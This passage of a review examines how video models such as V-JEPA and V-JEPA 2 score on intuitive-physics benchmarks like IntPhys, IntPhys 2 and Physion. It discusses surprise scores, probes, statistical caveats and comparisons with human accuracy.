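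Researchers have also documented the help they gave models. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best score for each principle because they wanted to measure the model's best performance. They noted that nobody tells an infant which principle is about to be tested. Using one context length throughout lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly, and the researchers gave untrained networks the same choice of settings, which is the right control. On *IntPhys 2*, Bordes and colleagues ran each model about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each level of difficulty.

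V-JEPA 2 scored near chance on *IntPhys 2* even with matched pairs and favourable settings, so its short memory is the main remaining reason to think the score understates its ability. The first V-JEPA had the same kinds of help on IntPhys, which makes its near-perfect score less impressive.

Researchers can also test whether a limitation explains a model's failure by imposing the same limitation on people, as Firestone suggested. They could show people 16 frames spread over a ten-second clip, or only the last three seconds. If people then fail as well, the model's failure was probably due to the missing frames. If people still get 90% right, the missing frames don't explain the model's failure.

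### A ball above a platform or a gap

Even under fair conditions, a surprise score is evidence of physical understanding only if impossible events raise it because they are impossible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a scene in which a ball falls towards a small platform that is either solid or has a gap in the middle. The ball either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. The four combinations form a quadruplet like the one with the ball and the brick.

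| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

The test used 256 rendered versions of the scene, with different ball sizes, heights, cameras and colours. V-JEPA 2 was given the first second of each clip, while the ball was still in the air, and predicted the next three seconds. A model that understood the scene should have had a higher error when the ball passed through the solid platform and when it stopped in mid-air above the gap.

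V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. Stopping above the solid platform raised the error by about 0.0067, and stopping above the gap raised it by about 0.0069. Averaged over the two settings, impossible clips had only about 0.0001 more error than possible ones. The surprise score therefore depended almost entirely on the ball's path and hardly at all on whether that path was physically possible.

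To classify single clips, Hristov and colleagues set one threshold on 24 separate versions of the scene and labelled every clip above it impossible. Balanced accuracy, which gives possible and impossible clips equal weight, was 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

| | Possible clips wrongly flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
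| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both together | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

The model correctly gave a high surprise score to almost every ball that hung in mid-air over the gap, but it also gave one to every ball that landed normally on the solid platform. The scores over the gap were therefore high for the wrong reason, and a test that used only the gap would have made the model look good. V-JEPA's best result on GRASP, 98% for support, could have a similar cause if most of the impossible clips there show an object staying up with nothing beneath it.

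One explanation is that V-JEPA 2 simply continues the motion it has seen. The ball is falling when the context ends, so a model that predicts it will keep falling will have a large error when the ball stops. This would fit V-JEPA's failure to beat untrained networks on solidity, though the experiment does not test the explanation directly.

The result is limited because all the clips come from one simple kind of scene. The paper reports no human judgements of the clips, so we don't know how obvious the gap is to people from each camera position. The shadows and hidden areas also differ between the platform and the gap. But the finding held when the researchers shifted the colours throughout each clip, and the opposite results in the two settings were far too consistent to be chance.

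Other tests also cast doubt on whether surprise means what it appears to. Hristov and colleagues took 192 *Physion++* videos and replaced each short window with a single frame repeated 16 times. Although nothing happens in these frozen windows, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error on them, on average, than on the originals. In a typical video, about 84% of the original windows scored no higher than their frozen versions. Perhaps a completely still clip is unusual for a model trained on ordinary video. Shifting the colours throughout a window slightly lowered the error, although it didn't change the movement. In both tests, the encoder processed the whole window, including the frames the model was supposed to predict, so the results apply more to that way of scoring than to true forecasting.

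Bordes and colleagues had seen something similar when they plotted V-JEPA's surprise over time for one simple scene. Surprise rose when a ball entered and sped up, but when the ball was due to reappear, surprise was no higher in the impossible clips than in the possible ones.

### Where in the clip the surprise comes from

A whole-clip score can also be right for a reason that has nothing to do with the violation. If a ball vanishes in the middle of the picture but the model's error is higher in a corner, averaging over the picture still counts the pair as correct. Xu and Cai checked for this by marking where and when each violation becomes visible. They compared the outlines of the object in the two matched clips, took the first frame in which the outlines differed as the start of the violation, and marked the area of the difference in each later frame. They then calculated

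difference = error on the impossible clip − error on the possible clip

in three ways: over the whole picture and all the predicted frames, over the whole picture but only during the violation, and over only the marked area during the violation. A positive difference counts as correct.

They trained their own V-JEPA model on BabyView, about 868 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of children aged 6 to 36 months. The encoder was small, with 86 million parameters, and the finished model had processed the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of video, counting repeats. An early version of it, saved after 10,000 of 83,250 training steps, gave these results on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts:

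| | Right in the marked area | Wrong in the marked area |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole clip | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole clip | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of them, the whole-clip score was correct even though the error at the violation gave the wrong answer. In one such pair, a small difference elsewhere in the picture outweighed a much clearer one in the marked area.

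This disagreement is mostly between two scores that were close to guessing, because the early model had not learned much. The model was right on 66 of the 150 pairs by the whole-clip score and 71 by the local one, both slightly below half. The scores agreed on about 89% of pairs before training began, 59% after 12,000 steps, and about 89% again at the end, so high agreement is not a sign of understanding either.

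The effect on stronger models varied. On continuity, the SAYCam model lost most of its apparent success, while a much larger V-JEPA model rose from about 68% to 73%. On inertia, all four models were below 50% by either score.

The local score has its own weakness. When a ball vanishes, the marked area shows a moving ball in the possible clip and plain background in the impossible one. The ball is probably harder to predict than the background, so the possible clip can have the higher error for that reason alone. Xu and Cai saw this pattern in an IntPhys example, where three of their four models had a higher error for the possible event, and they suspected that the ball's motion was responsible. Using full quadruplets would cancel the effect, because the ball would be present in one possible clip and one impossible clip.

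### What probes find inside the models

A model with weak surprise scores may still represent some of the physics. Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's features for *IntPhys 2* clips, and the probes classified 57.9% of clips correctly in scenes they had not seen. This result was modest but reliably above chance. The same kind of probe got 49.2% with VideoMAEv2's features and 50.0% with simple measures of colour and frame-to-frame change.

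The measurements also suggest why a probe might succeed where a surprise score fails. Switching from a possible clip to its impossible partner moved V-JEPA 2's final features by only about 2% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, while shifting the colours moved them by about 8%. A surprise score adds up all the differences, so a small physical one is easily lost among larger ones, whereas a probe can learn to give weight to the few features that matter.

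Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, found stronger signs of physics in video generators. A generator normally starts from noise, so it has no ready-made internal state for an existing clip. The researchers therefore ran the process backwards, from the clip to noise, in 100 steps. They recorded the generator's features along the way and trained linear probes on them to classify single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible.

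Averaged over both benchmarks, the probes got 81.3% right with the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.4% with a V-JEPA 2 model. All three generators beat all four of the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE models tested. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input scored at chance, so the useful features must arise inside the generators. This is surprising, because nobody trained the generators to predict what happens next.

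A trained probe might well learn to use the noise clue in the IntPhys clips. The chance-level result on the compressed input is only partial evidence against this, because a linear probe on the input could miss a slight change between frames that the generator's later layers make easier to detect. InfLevel is a useful second test because it uses filmed clips. Repeating the IntPhys part on the repaired clips would settle most of the doubt.

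Punzo and colleagues seem to contradict this result, because the generator in their study, LTX-Video, ranked last with their strongest probes. They built on work by Joseph and colleagues (2026), who had traced physical information through the layers of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. On *IntPhys 2*, Punzo and colleagues counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips got higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this standard in about one scene in six (17%). On Minimal Video Pairs, a model had to get both clips of a pair right. The table shows three of their six models.

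| | *IntPhys 2*, linear | *IntPhys 2*, attentive | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The two studies agree more than they appear to. Esmati and colleagues used linear probes, and LTX-Video also beats V-JEPA 2 here when the probes are linear. With the small neural network, which still reads features averaged over the clip, V-JEPA 2 leads by 54.2% to 45.1% on *IntPhys 2* and by 86.3% to 68.6% on Minimal Video Pairs. VideoMAE overtakes LTX-Video only with the attentive probe. One plausible explanation is that LTX-Video's features encode the answer in a simpler form. V-JEPA 2 may encode more of it in combinations of features that a linear probe can't use, and both V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE may encode more of it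 in spatial and temporal detail. LTX-Video's last place with attentive probes is fairly convincing, because the researchers tried it at four depths and ten noise levels, giving it 40 chances to score well, compared with four for each other model. The order of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE on *IntPhys 2* is much less certain, since V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs.

Probe scores also differ between laboratories. Punzo and colleagues got 51% of scenes fully right with a linear probe on VideoMAEv2, three times the rate expected from random scores, while Hristov and colleagues found nothing above chance in the same model family. Hristov and colleagues trained each probe on only about 34 scenes, which may be too few. A probe trained on more scenes may also be learning the few event designs that *IntPhys 2* repeats in different surroundings.

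The most puzzling result comes from encoders trained only on still images. Internò and colleagues ran each frame of a clip through four such networks and treated the features as points along a path. They measured how unevenly the path moved and how sharply it bent, then labelled the clip in each pair with the less regular path as impossible. Using the most confident network's answer, they sorted 93.3% of the *IntPhys 2* pairs correctly, while V-JEPA 2 and leading vision-language models had scored close to chance. They chose the layers and measures on *LikePhys* clips, so tuning on *IntPhys 2* does not explain the score.

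Internò and colleagues say that the link between these paths and physics is statistical, and that they do not think the networks represent physics. A comparison with brain recordings supports this view. In scenes where the wrong number of objects came out from behind a screen, one of their measures and a signal of human visual memory both changed after the violation. But while the objects were hidden, the human signal stayed elevated and the network's measure fell to about zero, leaving no record of what was behind the screen.

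It is odd, then, that this kind of measure does so well on *IntPhys 2*, where every clip depends on something that goes out of view. The violation may produce a visible jump in some clips, or the rendering may contain a clue, like the one that went unnoticed in IntPhys for years. Researchers should check for such a clue before treating 93.3% on those pairs as a sign of physical understanding, in this or any other method.

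A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) makes this point about linear probes in general, and mentions work in which Alam (2026) changed an encoder's physical expectations by pushing its features in a direction that a probe had identified. Such an intervention is better evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the information can affect what the model predicts.

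### Checks, in order

The cheap checks come first, since a failure there can save the cost of the rest.

1. Fix the window, context length, frame rate, question wording and number of runs before scoring the test clips. Tune them on separate clips, such as the *IntPhys 2* debug set.
2. Confirm that the model receives the frames that show the violation, and any earlier frames that the answer depends on. If it doesn't, a low score is uninformative.
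3. Score untrained networks and simple image statistics in the same way. If they beat chance, repair the clips before going on.
4. Freeze the clip on one frame, and separately shift its colours throughout. If either change moves the surprise score as much as a violation does, the score is a poor measure of physics.
5. Show the same movement where it is possible and where it is impossible, as with the platform and the gap. Report each setting separately, because an average can hide opposite results.
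6. Measure the error where and when the violation happens, and compare it with the whole-clip score.
7. Set one threshold on separate clips, apply it to single test clips, and report false alarms and misses next to people's. This is the closest match to what people do.
8. If the surprise score fails, train a linear probe and then a stronger one, keeping the test scenes apart from the training scenes. A good result means that the information is in the features. To claim that the model uses it, change those features and see whether its predictions change too.

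## Scores on possible and impossible events

Plausibility scores range from near-perfect to about chance, sometimes for the same model. V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys but 54% on IntPhys 2. People cite these results on opposite sides of the debate over whether machines have learned intuitive physics.

### V-JEPA on the older benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested their largest V-JEPA model on matched pairs from three benchmarks. Guessing would earn 50%.

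| Benchmark | V-JEPA | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 98% | 95% to 99% |
| GRASP | 66% | 64% to 68% |
| InfLevel, laboratory part | 62% | 60% to 63% |

VideoMAEv2, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks.

The public IntPhys clips make 180 pairs, so a score of 98% means getting about three pairs wrong. The ranges in the table account for chance variation in the choice of clips but not in training, which can affect scores a lot. Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times, and the resulting models had an average accuracy of 86% on permanence, with a standard deviation of nearly eight percentage points.

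They compared those five models with 20 untrained networks on each principle. In each cell, the first figure is V-JEPA's average and the second is the average for the untrained networks.

| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 86% / 51% | 71% / 54% | 72% / 53% |
| Continuity | 86% / 51% | 65% / 55% | Not tested |
| Shape stays the same | 84% / 52% | Not tested | Not tested |
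| Colour stays the same | Not tested | No reliable gain | Not tested |
| Support | Not tested | 98% / 58% | Not tested |
| Gravity | Not tested | 75% / 55% | No reliable gain |
| Inertia | Not tested | 62% / 54% | Not tested |
| Solidity | Not tested | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Collision | Not tested | No reliable gain | Not tested |

On GRASP, the untrained networks score well above 50%, so the clips must contain some clues unrelated to physics. V-JEPA's 62% on inertia should therefore be counted as a gain of about eight points over the untrained networks, rather than twelve over chance. The InfLevel failures on gravity and solidity are weak evidence, because V-JEPA never saw the opening scene that those clips depend on. This problem does not affect the GRASP failures on solidity and collision.

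V-JEPA's GRASP score also varies between studies. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on 2,048 GRASP pairs, using two frames of context for every clip. Fixing the context length lowered Garrido and colleagues' scores only slightly, so their choice of lengths probably isn't the main reason for the gap. A difference in the model version, or in the features used to measure the error, seems more likely. The Time-JEPA model, which is V-JEPA with extra training on physical time series, scored 57.8%, and a control model fine-tuned on video scored 55.6%.

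### V-JEPA against people on IntPhys

The claim that V-JEPA matches people is based on the private IntPhys test, which has 3,600 clips for each principle. The table shows error rates for single clips, where guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

| | Permanence | Shape | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest V-JEPA, highest surprise | 19% | 22% | 30% |
| Largest V-JEPA, mean surprise | 38% | 39% | 37% |
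| Smaller V-JEPA, highest surprise | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| People | 24% | 26% | 38% |

The largest model did at least as well as people on all three principles when scored by its highest surprise. The smaller model did worse than people on all three, although it was nearly perfect on matched pairs when scored by mean surprise. The claim that V-JEPA matches people therefore applies only to the largest model, scored by its highest surprise. The people were also online workers who made careless errors on trivially easy clips, so their scores are a fairly low standard for comparison.

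Garrido and colleagues also found that V-JEPA and people tended to do poorly on the same hidden events. On continuity, V-JEPA's error rate rose from 8% when the event was visible to 44% when a screen hid it, and people's rose from 28% to 47%. Both error rates on the hidden clips are close to what guessing would produce. The comparison uses averages for groups of clips, so it can't show whether V-JEPA and people get the same individual clips wrong.

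The telltale change in image noise may also have helped V-JEPA. When Garrido and colleagues compared matched clips with a hidden break in continuity, V-JEPA made errors on 25.6% of pairs when scored by its highest surprise, but only 0.2% when scored by its mean surprise. A faint clue that slightly raises surprise in many windows would produce this pattern, but a weak reaction to the violation itself could too. Testing V-JEPA on the repaired clips would help separate these explanations. Until then, its human-level score on IntPhys is doubtful.

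### The fall on *IntPhys 2*

Bordes and colleagues tested eight models on *IntPhys 2* in 2025. The last column gives accuracy on the original IntPhys where they reported it.

| | Main set | Held-out set | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | |
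| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.3% | 49.1% | |
| Cosmos | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | |

V-JEPA 2 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the comparison is not fair because the two models were tested differently. The prediction models (V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA, VideoMAEv2 and Cosmos) only had to give the impossible clip in each pair a higher surprise score than the possible one. Gemini and the other language models judged clips one at a time, as people did. The prediction models performed around chance when Bordes and colleagues scored them on single clips.

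### How to read a score near 50%

The standard error is the typical distance between a guessing model's score and 50%. For *n* independent yes-or-no items, it is 50/√*n* percentage points. The held-out set has 172 pairs, so the standard error is 3.8 points. V-JEPA 2's 56.4% is 6.4 points above chance, or about 1.7 standard errors. A guessing model would do at least that well about one time in 18, so this score alone is not good evidence that V-JEPA 2 can do the task.

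Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly lower, at 56.1%, but on 344 separate clips. With a standard error of 2.7 points, its score is about 2.3 standard errors above chance, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it does better than guessing.

These calculations assume that the 172 pairs are independent, but the pairs come from only 86 scenes. If a model always got both pairs in a scene right or both wrong, the standard error would rise to 5.4 points, and 56.4% would be only 1.2 standard errors above chance. A model that reacted only to the object's path, as in the ball-and-brick example, would score exactly 50% every time. It is therefore safer to calculate the range of uncertainty from whole scenes.

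The main set is larger, with 506 pairs, and V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5% on it is 3.4 standard errors above chance. But that score is the best of about a dozen runs. If a model guessed on twelve independent runs, its best score would average about 1.63 standard errors above chance, or about 53.6%. V-JEPA 2 did clearly better than that, and its held-out score, which came from a single run with the settings already chosen, is close to its main-set score. It probably sorts these pairs slightly better than chance.

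Selecting the best run does much more damage on small subsets. Each principle has only 52 fixed-camera pairs, so the standard error is 6.9 points, and the best of twelve guessing runs would average

50 + 1.63 × 6.9 ≈ 61%

V-JEPA's 63.5% on permanence with a fixed camera looks respectable until one compares it with that 61%. VideoMAEv2 got exactly the same score.

The 61% is an upper estimate because runs of one model on the same clips are not independent. If changing the settings never changed an answer, every run would score the same, and a guessing model would average 50%. The 16 fixed-camera scores from the four prediction models average 54.4%, which is what one might expect from guessing models whose runs are partly correlated. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the maximum raises scores when the results are noisy, and they advise caution about the subsets.

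V-JEPA 2's score on continuity with a moving camera is too high to dismiss in this way. It got 75% of the 68 pairs right, which is 4.1 standard errors above chance. Even allowing for four models, eight subsets and a dozen runs each, luck would produce a score that high only about 1% of the time. The model may detect some broken paths, or those clips may contain a clue that gives away the answer. It scored only 57.7% on continuity with a fixed camera, so the moving-camera clips should be checked before the model gets credit.

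### Why the scores fell

Camera movement does not explain the models' low scores. V-JEPA did better with a moving camera than with a fixed one on all four principles, and V-JEPA 2 did better on three. Both were close to chance with the fixed camera, the condition most like the original IntPhys.

Clutter doesn't explain V-JEPA 2's low score either. The model scored 54.0% on the easy clips, 58.5% on the medium ones and 59.4% on the hard ones, although the easy set is too small for the order to mean much. Clutter may matter more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell from 64.4% on the easy clips to 54.5% on the hard ones.

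Memory is a more plausible explanation, since objects stay hidden for longer than in the older benchmarks. In the scene where V-JEPA's surprise score was no higher when a ball failed to reappear, the model's window included the ball before it disappeared, almost 200 frames earlier. Bordes and colleagues conclude that looking so far back was too difficult for the model. However, a model that had never learned object permanence would give the same result. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it has no clips with the violation in plain view.

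The high IntPhys scores may also have depended on how the benchmark was built. Its matched clips are aligned pixel by pixel, and its makers stored every frame separately to avoid compression. *IntPhys 2* uses compressed video, and two renders of the same scene can differ in the clouds or the light. A small difference in surprise is therefore much easier to detect in IntPhys, whether it comes from physics or from the noise clue. This would explain why Cosmos fell from 85% to 49% and V-JEPA dropped too, though the two models are very different.

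V-JEPA 2 also scored 11 points below the original V-JEPA on IntPhys but nearly four points above it on *IntPhys 2*. If both benchmarks measured the same ability, the same model should usually score higher on both. Part of the IntPhys gap may come from which layers researchers used to measure the error. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the surprise test on IntPhys worked best with features from the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, not the final ones.

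The most likely explanation is that the first result relied heavily on simple, exactly matched clips, and that weak memory explains some of the remaining difference. A direct test would re-render the *IntPhys 2* scenes so that the violation is in plain view and is the only difference between the clips in each pair. If V-JEPA 2 still scored 57%, neither memory nor loose matching could be the main problem.

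### Scores published in 2026

Researchers have since tested more systems on *IntPhys 2*, but mostly with methods that are not comparable. Guessing gives a score of 50% in every row of this table.

| Date | System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Video generators and video encoders | Probes, single clips | About 55% to 68% on each principle |
| July 2026 | PhiZero | Likelihood, matched pairs | 56.3% |
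| July 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Typed answer, single clips | 49.9% |
| July 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B with PhysMRV | Typed answer with added text, single clips | 54.0% |
| November 2026 | V-JEPA 2 | Linear probe, single clips from unseen scenes | 57.9% |

The June results come from Esmati and colleagues, who used the same probes as in their work on IntPhys and InfLevel. All the models did much worse on *IntPhys 2*, and the generators no longer led the encoders. The generators were slightly ahead on solidity, and the encoders were ahead on immutability.

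*PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a four-second video into 256 symbols, each recording a small change in the scene. A second network, built from Qwen3-VL-4B, learns which symbols are likely to follow from the opening frame. To judge a pair of clips, the researchers convert both into symbols and pick the clip whose symbols the network assigns the higher probability. The model's 56.3% is the highest score in the paper's *IntPhys 2* table, but the table omits V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. The difference is about six pairs out of 506, too small to matter.

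The November figure of 57.9%, reported in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, is for clips shown in four versions, three of them with altered colours or brightness. On the original clips alone, the probe scored 54.8%, and a probe using simple colour and motion statistics scored 51.8%. The difference could easily be luck, since its 95% range, −1.3 to 8.3 points, includes zero.

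The highest published score is still Internò and colleagues' 93.3%, which may reflect a rendering clue.

A model could also answer correctly by responding to the wrong moment in the clip. *PhysTrace* (2026) introduces IntPhys2-Timing, which marks when the violation happens in each impossible video. Researchers can use it to check whether a model responds to the violation, such as a ball vanishing, or to something harmless five seconds earlier.

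Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* uses the 344 held-out clips. Even if the clips are independent, a single-clip score must exceed about 55% to be statistically distinguishable from guessing by the usual standard. Teams upload answers rather than models, so the leaderboard doesn't show how many settings a team tried on the main set beforehand or how many frames its model received.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published *IntPhys 2* scores for the newest GPT, Gemini or Claude models. The gap between 57% and 96% therefore applies to models from 2025 and some smaller ones from 2026, and doesn't show the current limit of AI. The nearest evidence is Gemini-4 Argon's low score on rendered clips in the test of sight and sound, but matching sounds to materials is a poor guide to whether the model would notice a vanishing ball.

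### Helping language models spot impossible events

Vision-language models are strongly biased toward calling events possible. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the models' training videos almost always show events that can happen. Overall accuracy on a balanced test does not reveal this bias.

Researchers have tried both retraining the models and giving them extra help at test time. In 2025, Motamed, Chen and colleagues introduced TRAVL, a method for training models to recognise implausible video, and a test called ImplausiBench. Wang and colleagues left the models unchanged and used the TRAVL training videos as a reference library. For each new clip, their system, PhysMRV, finds three training examples with similar physical events. It gives the model a description of the new clip, a list of the events in it, and the physical rules that applied in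 the three examples.

The results on the *IntPhys 2* main set show how little the models could tell the two kinds of clip apart.

| | Possible clips right | Impossible clips right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.9% | 23.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with PhysMRV | 81.0% | 26.9% | 54.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 1.2% | 49.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B with PhysMRV | 82.0% | 24.9% | 53.5% |

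On its own, Qwen3-VL labeled about 76% of the possible clips and about 76% of the impossible clips as possible. With PhysMRV, it labeled 81% of the possible clips and 73% of the impossible clips as possible. This is an improvement, but the model would still be useless as a detector because it would miss nearly three quarters of the violations. These models saw only one frame per second, so some violations may have been hard to see.

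On *IntPhys 2*, captioning the new clip seems to have helped Qwen3-VL at least as much as retrieving examples did. A caption alone raised accuracy from 49.9% to 52.2%, while the three matched examples alone raised it to 50.4%. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that retrieving the examples was the main reason for the improvement.

PhysMRV made a larger difference on GRASP, where it raised Qwen3-VL's overall accuracy from 48.4% to 58.0%. The share of impossible clips the model identified correctly rose from 2% to 50%, but its accuracy on possible clips fell from 95% to 66%. Much of the change therefore came from the model labeling more clips of both kinds impossible. InternVL shifted further in this direction, labeling half of the possible clips impossible with PhysMRV.

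ImplausiBench has 150 scenarios, each with a plausible and an implausible video. The model has to choose the option that describes the right outcome or fault, not just answer yes or no. PhysMRV raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 55% to 59%.

 

The 59% makes the model look better than it is, because the model called 99% of the plausible videos plausible but only 33% of the implausible ones implausible. The two kinds are equally common, so it identified the actual fault in somewhere between 19% and 33% of the implausible videos. Without PhysMRV, the range was 11% to 29%. Wang and colleagues did not test a model retrained with TRAVL alongside theirs, so we can't tell from their results whether retraining works better than a reference library.

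## Predicting outcomes: accuracy and agreement with people

Video models have come closest to people at predicting contact. V-JEPA 2 is nearly as accurate as people on Physion, but its answers often differ from theirs. Li and colleagues take this as a hint that the model relies more on cues in the scene than on simulation.

### What the 2021 models could do

Physion has 1,200 test clips, 150 from each of its eight scenarios. In half of them the red object ends up touching the yellow one. Bear and colleagues gave each vision model an encoder, which turned the opening frames into features, and a predictor, which continued those features into the future. They then fitted a simple probe to turn the features into a yes or no. Averaging their published scores over the eight scenarios gives these results, where guessing would score 50%:

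| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SVG, which predicts future frames | 56% |
| CSWM, which learns object-like features without labels | 58% |
| RPIN, which learns from labelled object positions | 61% |
| DeiT, an image classifier with an added predictor | 64% |
| Three simulators given exact positions | 70% to 71% |
| People | 75% |

The vision models' predictors seem to have contributed nothing, since probes given both the predicted and observed features did no better than probes given only the observed ones. The models' correct answers probably came from cues in the first 1.5 seconds, such as where the objects were and which way they were moving.

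The simulators did better. One of them, DPI-Net, matched people's overall accuracy when Bear and colleagues trained it on all eight scenarios together. The averages in the table are lower, apparently because they include versions trained on fewer scenarios. Even with exact positions, the best simulator got 79% on rolling and sliding objects, where people got 88%. But on linked objects, the best simulator got 73% and people got 64%, perhaps because exact positions show whether a ring is really around a post.

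The more accurate models also gave answers more like people's, although none agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. Bear and colleagues saw this as weak evidence that human judgement is tuned for this kind of prediction. But the link between accuracy and agreement is partly arithmetic. People are right about three times out of four, so a model that is right more often will match them more often, even if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

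### Hidden properties

In *Physion++*, the answer depends on a property such as weight or bounciness, which the viewer has to work out from an earlier part of the video. Tung and colleagues found that people got only 60% right. The best video model, SlotFormer, which represents a scene as a set of objects, got 56.7%. DPI-Net got 60.2%, mostly because it scored 75.9% on mass. Its mass score fell to 60.1% without the part of the video that reveals the mass. No other model showed a clear sign of using the hidden property.

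SlotFormer's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.12, the highest of any model. The average answers of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.37, but a model could score higher than that. Each clip has only about eight human answers, so the averages are noisy, and splitting the group makes them noisier. The standard correction for splitting gives a reliability of 2 × 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.54 for the whole group, so a perfect model of the average person would correlate with the observed averages at about √0.54, or 0.73. SlotFormer was therefore further from matching people than the comparison with 0.37 suggests.

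Newer systems have not done much better. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 384 *Physion++* clips of rigid objects. Gemini-3-Flash scored 51.6%, GPT-5.5 scored 58.1%, and the paper's own system scored 59.6%, only six clips more than GPT-5.5. That system uses Gemini-3-Flash to direct programs that rebuild the scene in 3D, estimate friction and bounciness, and simulate the motion that follows. These scores are close to the human 60%, which also covers cloth and liquids, but matching people means little on a test they find this hard.

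Reconstructing the scene seems to be the difficult part. Yang and colleagues traced 117 of their system's errors on another benchmark and found that about 92% came from reconstructing the objects and their motion, and few from later reasoning. This fits the 2021 conclusion that vision models mainly had trouble extracting objects from pixels.

### V-JEPA 2 reaches human accuracy

Li and colleagues compared three encoders with about 300 million parameters each. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 were trained on video, and DINOv2 on still images. Each received eight frames from the first 1.5 seconds. The researchers trained an attentive probe on 8,005 labelled clips, repeated the training from eight random starting points, and averaged the scores.

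| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 | People | V-JEPA 2 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 75.6% | 72.7% | 60.7% | 63.8% | +11.8 |
| Contain | 80.8% | 73.4% | 72.2% | 76.0% | +4.8 |
| Support | 80.3% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 75.5% | +4.8 |
| Collide | 83.8% | 77.8% | 70.6% | 80.3% | +3.5 |
| Drop | 69.7% | 66.4% | 66.2% | 74.0% | −4.3 |
| Drape | 60.9% | 55.5% | 61.1% | 67.7% | −6.8 |
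| Dominoes | 58.2% | 44.8% | 57.5% | 68.7% | −10.5 |
| Roll | 75.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 87.7% | −11.8 |
| All clips | 73.2% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 74.2% | −1.0 |

With only 150 clips per scenario, a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. The clear differences are therefore V-JEPA 2's lead on linked objects and its lower scores on rolling and dominoes. Li and colleagues put little weight on the rolling result because some clips with ledges are sensitive to how the scene was rendered.

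Li and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA 2 does well when the layout of the scene is enough to give the answer, and badly when one event has to cause another. The domino results fit this account. DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, did as well on those clips as V-JEPA 2, so learning from video seems not to have helped V-JEPA 2 there. The results for linked objects fit less well. Li and colleagues count linked objects among the scenarios that depend on layout, but they also attribute DINOv2's low score there to motion over time being critical. If motion is critical, V-JEPA 2's largest advantage over people is in a scenario that needs more than layout.

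### Calculating agreement

Li and colleagues compared the majority vote of V-JEPA 2's eight probes with the majority vote of about 100 people on each clip. The two gave the same answer on 73.6% of clips. Cohen's kappa shows how much of this exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If each side says yes to half the clips, they will agree on 50% by chance, so

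V-JEPA 2 and people: (0.736 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.47

Two halves of the human group: (0.952 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.90

The published values are 0.48 and 0.91. The small differences probably come from rounding and from averaging over repeated samples.

This version of kappa gives credit for being right, which is why two fairly accurate observers score above zero even if their mistakes are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, removed this effect with a measure they call error consistency. It uses the same formula, but the expected agreement depends on how accurate the two observers are:

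expected agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Unrelated mistakes now give a score of zero, however accurate the observers are.

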